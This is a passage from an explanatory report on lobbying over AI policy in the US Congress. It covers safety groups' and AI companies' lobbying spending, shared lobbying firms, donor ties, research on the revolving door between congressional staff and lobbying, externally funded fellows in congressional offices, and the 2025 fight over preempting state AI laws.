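The figures are not directly comparable, because the lower two cover payments to a single firm and omit whatever the groups spent on their own staff. ARI's total may also count some money twice. ARI's own reports should already include its fees to outside firms, but Legis1 may have added the $980,000 it attributes to three of those firms on top.

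The AI Policy Network's fundraising page, Starr's *Support the AI Policy Network for AGI preparedness lobbying*, put the network's needs for 2025 at $1.17 million. The network had received $629,000 in the previous 12 months and had pledges for another $125,000, all from individuals. About 65% of the money was for core staff and 20% for outside lobbying firms. If those shares apply to the whole budget, outside lobbying would cost about $234,000 a year. Over the past year, the network had also held more than two dozen private events with members of Congress, mostly dinners and about half with each party. Someone has to persuade the members to come, so these events are not an inexpensive substitute for former staff.

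ARI's largest known grant is $3 million over two years from Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving. The grant was for general support, so ARI could also spend it on research and communications. The Future of Life Institute's main source of wealth is a 2021 gift of cryptocurrency from Ethereum co-founder Buterin, worth about $665 million at the time. The institute's payments to Dentons are a tiny fraction of that, so a lack of money does not explain why its outside lobbying is smaller than ARI's.

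### A lobbying firm shared with Anthropic

Kountoupes Denham Carr & Reid has registered to lobby for both ARI and Anthropic. Its work for ARI began on 15 March 2024, according to the U.S. Senate database, and its work for Anthropic on 17 December 2025.

ProPublica's *Lobbying by Americans for Responsible Innovation* lists six people at the firm who worked for ARI in 2024. One is Lisa Kountoupes, a former policy adviser to the chairman of the House Energy and Commerce Committee who later became a White House liaison to the House. Another is Patrick Hayes, who was chief of staff to Joe Manchin, for whom Calidas had also worked. The list also includes Peluso and Hechavarria, the two former congressional staffers on the firm's registration for Anthropic. That registration does not name Kountoupes.

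The two engagements probably overlapped, at least briefly. Legis1 placed Kountoupes's firm on ARI's "existing roster" when ARI added Neil Hill Global Strategies in January 2026, a few weeks after the Anthropic work began. But the same article says ARI had "previously engaged" Kountoupes's firm, which leaves some doubt, and the Senate's record gives a start date for ARI but no end date. Even if the engagements overlapped, Peluso and Hechavarria could have stopped working for ARI earlier, because ProPublica's list includes everyone the firm has ever named for the client.

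Because ARI and Anthropic share a firm, a congressional office could hear from the same former colleague on behalf of a company and of a group that wants that company regulated. Sharing a firm is not evidence that the two coordinate. So many federal lobbyists now work on AI, according to Public Citizen's *Generative Influence*, that some firms were bound to have clients on several sides.

ARI's newest lobbying firm, Neil Hill, is an exception to the usual pattern. Legis1 reported that the firm's two lobbyists were registering for the first time and had no experience in Congress, and concluded that ARI wanted technical expertise more than access.

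### Who pays for the advocacy?

Critics argue that safety groups present themselves as independent while relying on donors close to AI companies. In November 2025, David Sacks, President Trump's AI adviser, blamed public distrust of AI on a "Doomer Industrial Complex" (Roytburg, 2025, *You don’t hate AI because of genuine dislike*). Sacks relied on work by the researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who traced more than $1 billion for work on existential risk from AI to a few philanthropists. Most of them belonged to effective altruism, a movement that tries to find ways to do the most good with available resources. The $1 billion includes money for studying the risks, so it does not measure lobbying.

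By September 2026, the argument focused more on Anthropic. In *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells*, Crozier (2026) accused the company's allies of backing organisations that warn about AI. That month, senior Pentagon officials also attacked effective altruism by name. In *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*, Forlini (2026) described such attacks as a way to discredit wider public anxiety before it led to legislation.

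One of ARI's funders, Coefficient Giving, has ties to Anthropic. *AI safety money floods into political races* (Curi, 2026) described the philanthropy as close to many AI executives, especially at Anthropic. Its main donor, the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, was an early investor in Anthropic. Its co-founder Holden Karnofsky is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, and joined the company in 2025.

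Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) answers critics of its funding by stating, in *Steering AI Policy in the Right Direction*, that it takes no money from for-profit corporations or non-US entities and that its donors do not run it. This rule excludes donations from Anthropic or OpenAI but allows the ties that the critics object to, such as gifts from an AI company's employees or from a foundation whose donor owns shares in one. ARI publishes the names of its main supporters, which lets outsiders look for such ties, but the list does not show how much each one gave.

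Open Philanthropy told Roytburg that it supports "thoughtful nonpartisan work" to manage AI's risks while realising its benefits. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, argued that the belief that AI is dangerous is not wrong just because a rich donor holds it. He is right, but a group's funding still matters to a congressional office judging how independent its advice is.

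Defenders also point to how much money the other side has. Brendan Steinhauser, who heads the Alliance for Secure AI Action, told POGO that "all of the money" was on the side of no regulation. That is an exaggeration. Safety groups and individual donors spent $48 million on campaigns in the 2026 election cycle, according to an analysis that Curi reported. Some of the donors worked at AI companies, including a researcher at OpenAI. Researchers sometimes want rules that their employers do not want, so a donor's job is a poor guide to whose interests the money serves.

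The most direct corporate link is through Public First, a separate network of political groups launched in 2025 by Carson, ARI's president, and Stewart, who works for the AI Policy Network's lobbying team. Anthropic gave $20 million to its nonprofit arm, Public First Action, on condition that the money not be used to influence federal elections. Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who’s funding them* criticised Public First Action for passing at least $5.5 million from other, anonymous donors to political committees. ARI's rule on corporate money does not prevent Carson from helping to lead a group that accepts it.

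## Did these moves change who writes AI policy in Congress?

The moves probably helped AI companies and safety groups get their views heard in Congress. Hardly any of the people who left were AI specialists, so their departures did not strip Congress of that group. The arrival of fellows, who work in congressional offices while outside organisations pay their salaries, changed who works on AI bills more clearly than the departures did.

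Critics of the revolving door say former staff sell access to their old colleagues, and that Congress loses expertise when they leave. Others reply that clients pay mainly for knowledge of policy and procedure. Economists and political scientists have tested these claims on lobbyists in general. The four main studies use data from 2016 or earlier, years before OpenAI or Anthropic hired a lobbyist, so their results apply to AI only by analogy.

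### Access to former colleagues

Blanes i Vidal, Draca and Fons-Rosen (2012), in *Revolving door lobbyists*, found that the revenue of lobbyists who had once worked for a senator fell by 24% when that senator left office. The drop was immediate and lasting, and it was larger for more senior senators. Since a senator's departure doesn't change what a lobbyist knows about tax law or Senate procedure, the drop suggests that clients were paying partly for access to the senator.

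An earlier version of the paper, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The Value of Political Connections* (2010), also found a sharp drop in a few cases where the senator left unexpectedly. That makes it less likely that the lobbyists' business was already declining along with the senator's career.

Another possible explanation, besides access, is that clients were paying for knowledge about that one senator, such as how the office made decisions and which arguments worked there. This knowledge also loses its value when the senator leaves. Reginald Babin, the former chief counsel to Chuck Schumer who lobbied for OpenAI, could have offered both access and this knowledge.

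In *Labor Markets, Policymaking, and Representation in Congress*, McCrain (2020) matched congressional payroll records with lobbying reports from 2000 to 2016 and counted how many of each new lobbyist's former office colleagues still worked in Congress. The average was 70, and a lobbyist with 128 could expect to bring in about $118,000 more in the first year. After controlling for the seniority of the lobbyist's former job in Congress, McCrain found that the number of former colleagues still made a statistically detectable difference, but having a former boss in office did not.

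These sums measure what clients paid lobbying firms, not what the lobbyists earned or achieved. McCrain credits every lobbyist on a contract with the whole fee, so a $50,000 contract with five lobbyists counts as $50,000 for each. His results held when he divided the fees among them. Ability may also explain why some lobbyists have both more colleagues and more clients. He tested for this in several ways, but ability is hard to observe.

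If the same pattern holds for AI, the most useful recruits are people who left Congress recently and had worked in several offices. Justin Maturo, who joined Anthropic's team within three months of leaving the House, fits that description, but Anthony Cimino, who left a House committee in 2012, does not. David Peluso and Jared Powell had both been chief of staff to Cathy McMorris Rodgers, but she left the House in January 2025, before either appeared in a filing for Anthropic. Their value to the company must therefore come from other contacts or their knowledge.

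McCrain left out in-house lobbyists because companies do not report separate revenue for them, so his estimates do not directly cover half of the 20 former staff who have lobbied for OpenAI and Anthropic. The estimates also exclude people who never register as lobbyists. d'Este, Draca and Fons-Rosen (2024) found that lobbying firms' revenue rose by 10 to 20% when former congressional officials joined them without registering, mainly because the firms won new clients. Lists of registered lobbyists therefore probably omit some influential people.

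### Knowledge of policy and procedure

In *Is It Whom You Know or What You Know?*, Bertrand, Bombardini and Trebbi (2014) compared contacts with expertise directly, using records on about 37,000 lobbyists from 1999 to 2008. They treated a lobbyist as connected to a politician if the lobbyist had donated to the politician's campaign, and as a specialist if the lobbyist worked on a narrow range of issues.

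When politicians moved to new committees, lobbyists connected to them tended to switch to the new committees' subjects. A lobbyist might work on health while a politician they were connected to sat on a health committee, then on defence after that politician moved to a defence committee. This pattern is hard to explain if lobbyists sell only expertise.

Politicians did seem to value expertise, though, and were apparently more willing to listen to opponents who knew the subject. About 17% of the non-specialists connected to a politician belonged to the opposing party, and the share was 9 percentage points higher among specialists.

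Clients paid more for political connections than for expertise. With other factors held equal, the fee on an outside firm's lobbying report was 3 to 5% higher if the team included a specialist in one of the issues the report covered, and 8 to 10% higher if it included someone connected to a politician who worked on one of those issues.

Bertrand and her co-authors also found that when Congress became busier on an issue, non-specialists started lobbying on it, but specialists did not earn more. This closely matches the AI boom. The number of federal AI lobbyists has grown quickly since 2022, and most of the former staff who lobbied for OpenAI and Anthropic have no visible connection to AI policy. The study also found that lobbyists linked to a party earned more while that party held power, which fits OpenAI's turn to a Republican firm after the 2024 election.

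The study may undervalue knowledge of procedure. Someone who can steer any bill through a committee will tend to work on many subjects, so the study classifies them as a non-specialist. *From the Halls of Congress to K Street* describes an argument by the political scientists LaPira and Thomas that clients pay for people who understand the process from the inside as a kind of insurance when government policy is uncertain. AI companies have faced uncertain policy since 2023, which would explain why they hired so many former chiefs of staff and legislative directors.

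### What Congress loses

The prospect of a lobbying job may affect staff before they leave. In *Exit Strategy*, Shepherd and You (2019) studied people who worked in Congress between 2001 and 2014, 4,520 of whom became lobbyists. House members who employed future lobbyists sponsored more bills and were better at moving them forward. The study found no such link in the Senate.

The link also appeared in the future lobbyists' last terms in Congress, but not when the staffer could not have planned the move because the member had left suddenly, for example after losing an election. Shepherd and You conclude that staff work harder when they are about to look for a lobbying job. This extra effort raises Congress's output, but not evenly across policy areas. Offices with future lobbyists on staff sponsored more bills in areas that interest lobbying clients, such as health and commerce, and had more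 contact with lobbying firms.

A staffer who hopes to work for an AI company would have similar reasons to take on AI bills and meet with the company often. There is little sign of this so far, since few of the staffers hired had worked on AI in Congress.

These moves cannot have removed much AI expertise from Congress. Of the nearly 40 former staff named as lobbyists for AI companies and safety groups, only Tony Samp has a documented record of writing AI legislation, and he left before ChatGPT existed.

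Congress's shortage of technical staff is much older than these moves. In 1995 Congress closed its Office of Technology Assessment, which had advised members on technical subjects. In 2017, McCrain warned in *Cashing In On Connections* that both the number of congressional staff and their inflation-adjusted pay had fallen. In 2022 the House raised members' office budgets by 21% and set a minimum staff salary of $45,000.

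Travis Moore, a former legislative director to Representative Henry Waxman, told Bordelon (2023, *Key Congress Staffers in AI Debate Are Funded by Tech Giants*) that he had to work out Waxman's position on a cybersecurity bill. He found nobody in Congress who could answer the technical questions, so he asked a big technology company. Moore later founded TechCongress, a nonprofit that pays for technologists to work in congressional offices. He said two-thirds of its fellows wanted to stay in Congress but fewer than a third were able to.

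### Fellows on outside salaries

By late 2023, externally funded fellows worked in most of the offices that led on AI. Politico's October 2023 investigation, *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, covered the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit that places technology fellows in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks. Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) effectively created Horizon in 2022 and set aside nearly $3 million for its first group of fellows.

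Two months later, Bordelon reported on six AI fellows placed by the American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS), which has sent scientists to work in government for 50 years. Microsoft, OpenAI, Google, IBM and Nvidia provided about 35% of the money for these six fellows. The rest came from foundations, nonprofits and individuals, including $150,000 from Horizon.

The table combines the placements in both articles. It includes TechCongress fellows whom Bordelon described as working on AI policy.

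| Office in late 2023 | Horizon | AAAS | TechCongress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sen. Heinrich | ✓ | ✓ | |
| Sen. Rounds | ✓ | ✓ | |
| Sen. Young | ✓ (biosecurity) | | |
| Sen. Blumenthal | ✓ | | |
| Sen. Thune | | | ✓ |
| Sens. Wyden, Cassidy and Kelly | | ✓ (one each) | |
| Senate Commerce Committee | ✓ | | ✓ |
| Senate Banking Committee | | ✓ | |
| House Science Committee | ✓ | | ✓ |

Heinrich, Rounds and Young, Schumer's three partners in the AI Insight Forums, each had a Horizon fellow. Blumenthal's fellow had worked at OpenAI immediately before coming to Congress, while the senator was preparing a plan to license AI companies. Thune introduced an AI accountability bill in November 2023, shortly before Bordelon reported that a TechCongress fellow was working on AI policy in Thune's office. The fellow therefore has a closer connection to the bill than Thune's former counsel, who now works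 for the Future of Life Institute, but this does not show that the fellow wrote any of it.

### Did the fellows help write bills?

Some evidence suggests that Horizon's fellows helped with legislation. An Open Philanthropy web page said that fellows would be involved in "drafting legislation" and in educating members. Photographs from the first Insight Forum, which was closed to the press, show at least two fellows, from the offices of Heinrich and Rounds.

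The offices gave differing accounts:

- Heinrich's spokesperson said the senator decides policy himself and that the fellow always works under senior aides.
- Young's office said its fellow had "limited involvement in AI policymaking".
- The House Science Committee said its fellow helped advance the committee's AI priorities under the direction of policy staff.
- An aide at the Senate Commerce Committee said its fellow had worked largely on policy related to the CHIPS and Science Act, which includes AI research provisions. The committee later hired the fellow full-time.
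- Blumenthal's spokesperson would not say whether the fellow was working on the licensing plan, but said the senator makes independent decisions.
- Rounds's office did not respond.

This evidence shows that fellows paid from outside Congress have done the ordinary work of legislative staff, which no lobbyist can do from outside the office. It does not connect any fellow to a particular clause in legislation.

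### The conflict-of-interest dispute

Tim Stretton of the watchdog group POGO argued that fellows should not work on issues where their funder has a policy interest, or draft legislation that could benefit their backers. He described the Horizon programme as the AI industry "inserting its staffers into Congress". David Skaggs, a former Democratic congressman who had chaired the board of the Office of Congressional Ethics, wanted full disclosure of where the fellows came from.

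Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot, replied that the programme does not pursue particular policy goals, choose fellows for their beliefs about long-term risk or direct them to particular offices. Mike Levine, a spokesperson for Open Philanthropy, said the funder had played no active part in selecting, training or placing the fellows. He called the idea that it or its grantees were seeking profit "misguided".

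An earlier document somewhat weakens the denial about selection. In August 2022, Open Philanthropy wrote that the fellowship would consider candidates who shared its interest in "global catastrophic risks", but also that it valued ideological diversity and did not expect candidates to share a particular worldview.

Stretton also describes a philanthropy as if it were the industry. Open Philanthropy had ties to OpenAI and Anthropic, but the companies disagreed on licensing, the policy that worried critics most. Sam Altman of OpenAI had urged Congress to license advanced AI, while Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, opposed licensing because it looked like "picking winners". The AI researcher Deborah Raji argued that licences would entrench the leading companies, since few others could meet the requirements. Levine answered that the rules would burden those companies most. Funding from people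 with strong views on AI risk can still influence an office's priorities, even if nobody profits from it.

The corporate interest was more direct in the AAAS programme. Craig Mundie, a former Microsoft executive who advised both Microsoft's chief executive and OpenAI, proposed the programme and helped raise the money for it. He said he had acted on his own initiative. AAAS said the companies could not choose the fellows or the offices they worked in. Stretton compared the arrangement to banks paying staff on the Banking Committee.

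Defenders of fellowships argue that they make Congress less dependent on lobbyists. An aide to Ron Wyden told Bordelon that offices were "woefully underfunded and understaffed", and Moore said that fellows' technical knowledge made them better checks on special interests. TechCongress took its first money from LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman but later stopped accepting corporate funding. Kevin Kosar, who studies Congress at the American Enterprise Institute, raised a different problem, which is that fellows usually leave within a year or two, so Congress has to start again with new ones.

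There are few later figures on where fellows went. *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, a page on the third-party site Longterm Wiki, says that Horizon has placed more than 150 people and that over 90% moved into full-time policy or government jobs. Policy jobs could include work at think tanks or advocacy groups, so the figure does not show how many stayed in Congress.

### Whose text gets into a bill?

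Lobbyists have provided lawmakers with statements and proposals on subjects other than AI. Bertrand and her co-authors cite press reports that lobbyists for the biotechnology company Genentech wrote all or part of statements by more than a dozen lawmakers in the 2009 health care debate, and that lobbyists for major banks first suggested a central provision of a 2008 housing bill.

Politico reported that in April 2023 Jeff Alstott, a scientist at the think tank RAND, sent members of the Omidyar Network a detailed plan for licensing advanced AI. He wrote that he had shared it with about 40 congressional staffers from both parties. He also asked the recipients to keep it off the public internet, which RAND said was because the plan was not yet final. Later that year, Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, published a framework for AI legislation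 that included licensing.

Altman had also called for licensing, so the order of events does not prove that the senators used Alstott's plan. Alstott had worked in the Biden White House and contacted congressional staff while at a think tank, so this is also not a case of a former congressional aide becoming a lobbyist.

Lobbying filings cannot settle such questions because they list subjects and bill numbers but not the wording a lobbyist proposed. Lawyers in the Office of the Legislative Counsel also write the clauses in their own words, so the finished bill would show no trace of a lobbyist even if the idea was entirely the lobbyist's.

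A company's support for a bill does not show that the company wrote it. OpenAI endorsed Heinrich's CREATE AI Act while Samp's firm was lobbying for the company, but by then Heinrich had worked on AI legislation for years and already thought the subject was important.

### Preemption and the turn to the states

The biggest federal fight over AI policy in 2025 was about preemption, meaning whether federal law should override state AI laws. In May the House voted 215 to 214 for a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. In the Senate, Ted Cruz and Marsha Blackburn negotiated a five-year version, but Blackburn abandoned the deal, and on 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the provision. Republican leaders then tried to put preemption into the annual defence bill and gave up in December. That month President Trump signed an executive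 order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, but an executive order cannot override state law as an act of Congress can.

The defeats show the limits of the industry's influence, but not every company lost. OpenAI had asked the federal government for relief from state AI rules in March 2025, while Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly opposed the ten-year ban in June. Both companies employed former congressional staff throughout this period.

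Congress passed the Take It Down Act, which became law in May 2025 and makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-generated ones, but it had not agreed on broader rules. In September 2026, Curi described OpenAI's state strategy as a way around Congress's inability to pass technology laws. The idea is that if several large states adopt similar rules, companies will in effect have a national standard without a federal law. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's top lobbyist, calls this "reverse federalism." Curi reported that OpenAI had already influenced AI transparency laws in California and New York.

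This strategy requires contacts in state government, and a Senate aide's former colleagues are of little use in Albany or Sacramento. The three policy hires that OpenAI announced that month were all to work with the states.

These results are a poor measure of the former aides' influence. A failed bill can be a success for a lobbyist whose client wanted to stop it, and most bills fail without any help from lobbyists. In the preemption fight, state officials and child-safety campaigners also opposed the ban, so the vote is not a measure of how much any one group's lobbyists contributed. A lobbyist on the losing side may still have won something, such as a narrower clause in an unpublished draft.

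It is also hard to tell whether a former aide influenced a bill that passed. According to research that McCrain reviews, lobbyists mostly work with lawmakers who already agree with them, and help those lawmakers with information and labour. A sponsor who meets a former aide and then introduces a bill the aide's client likes may have planned to introduce it anyway. Showing that the aide made a difference would require drafts from before and after the meeting, and some evidence of why the wording changed.
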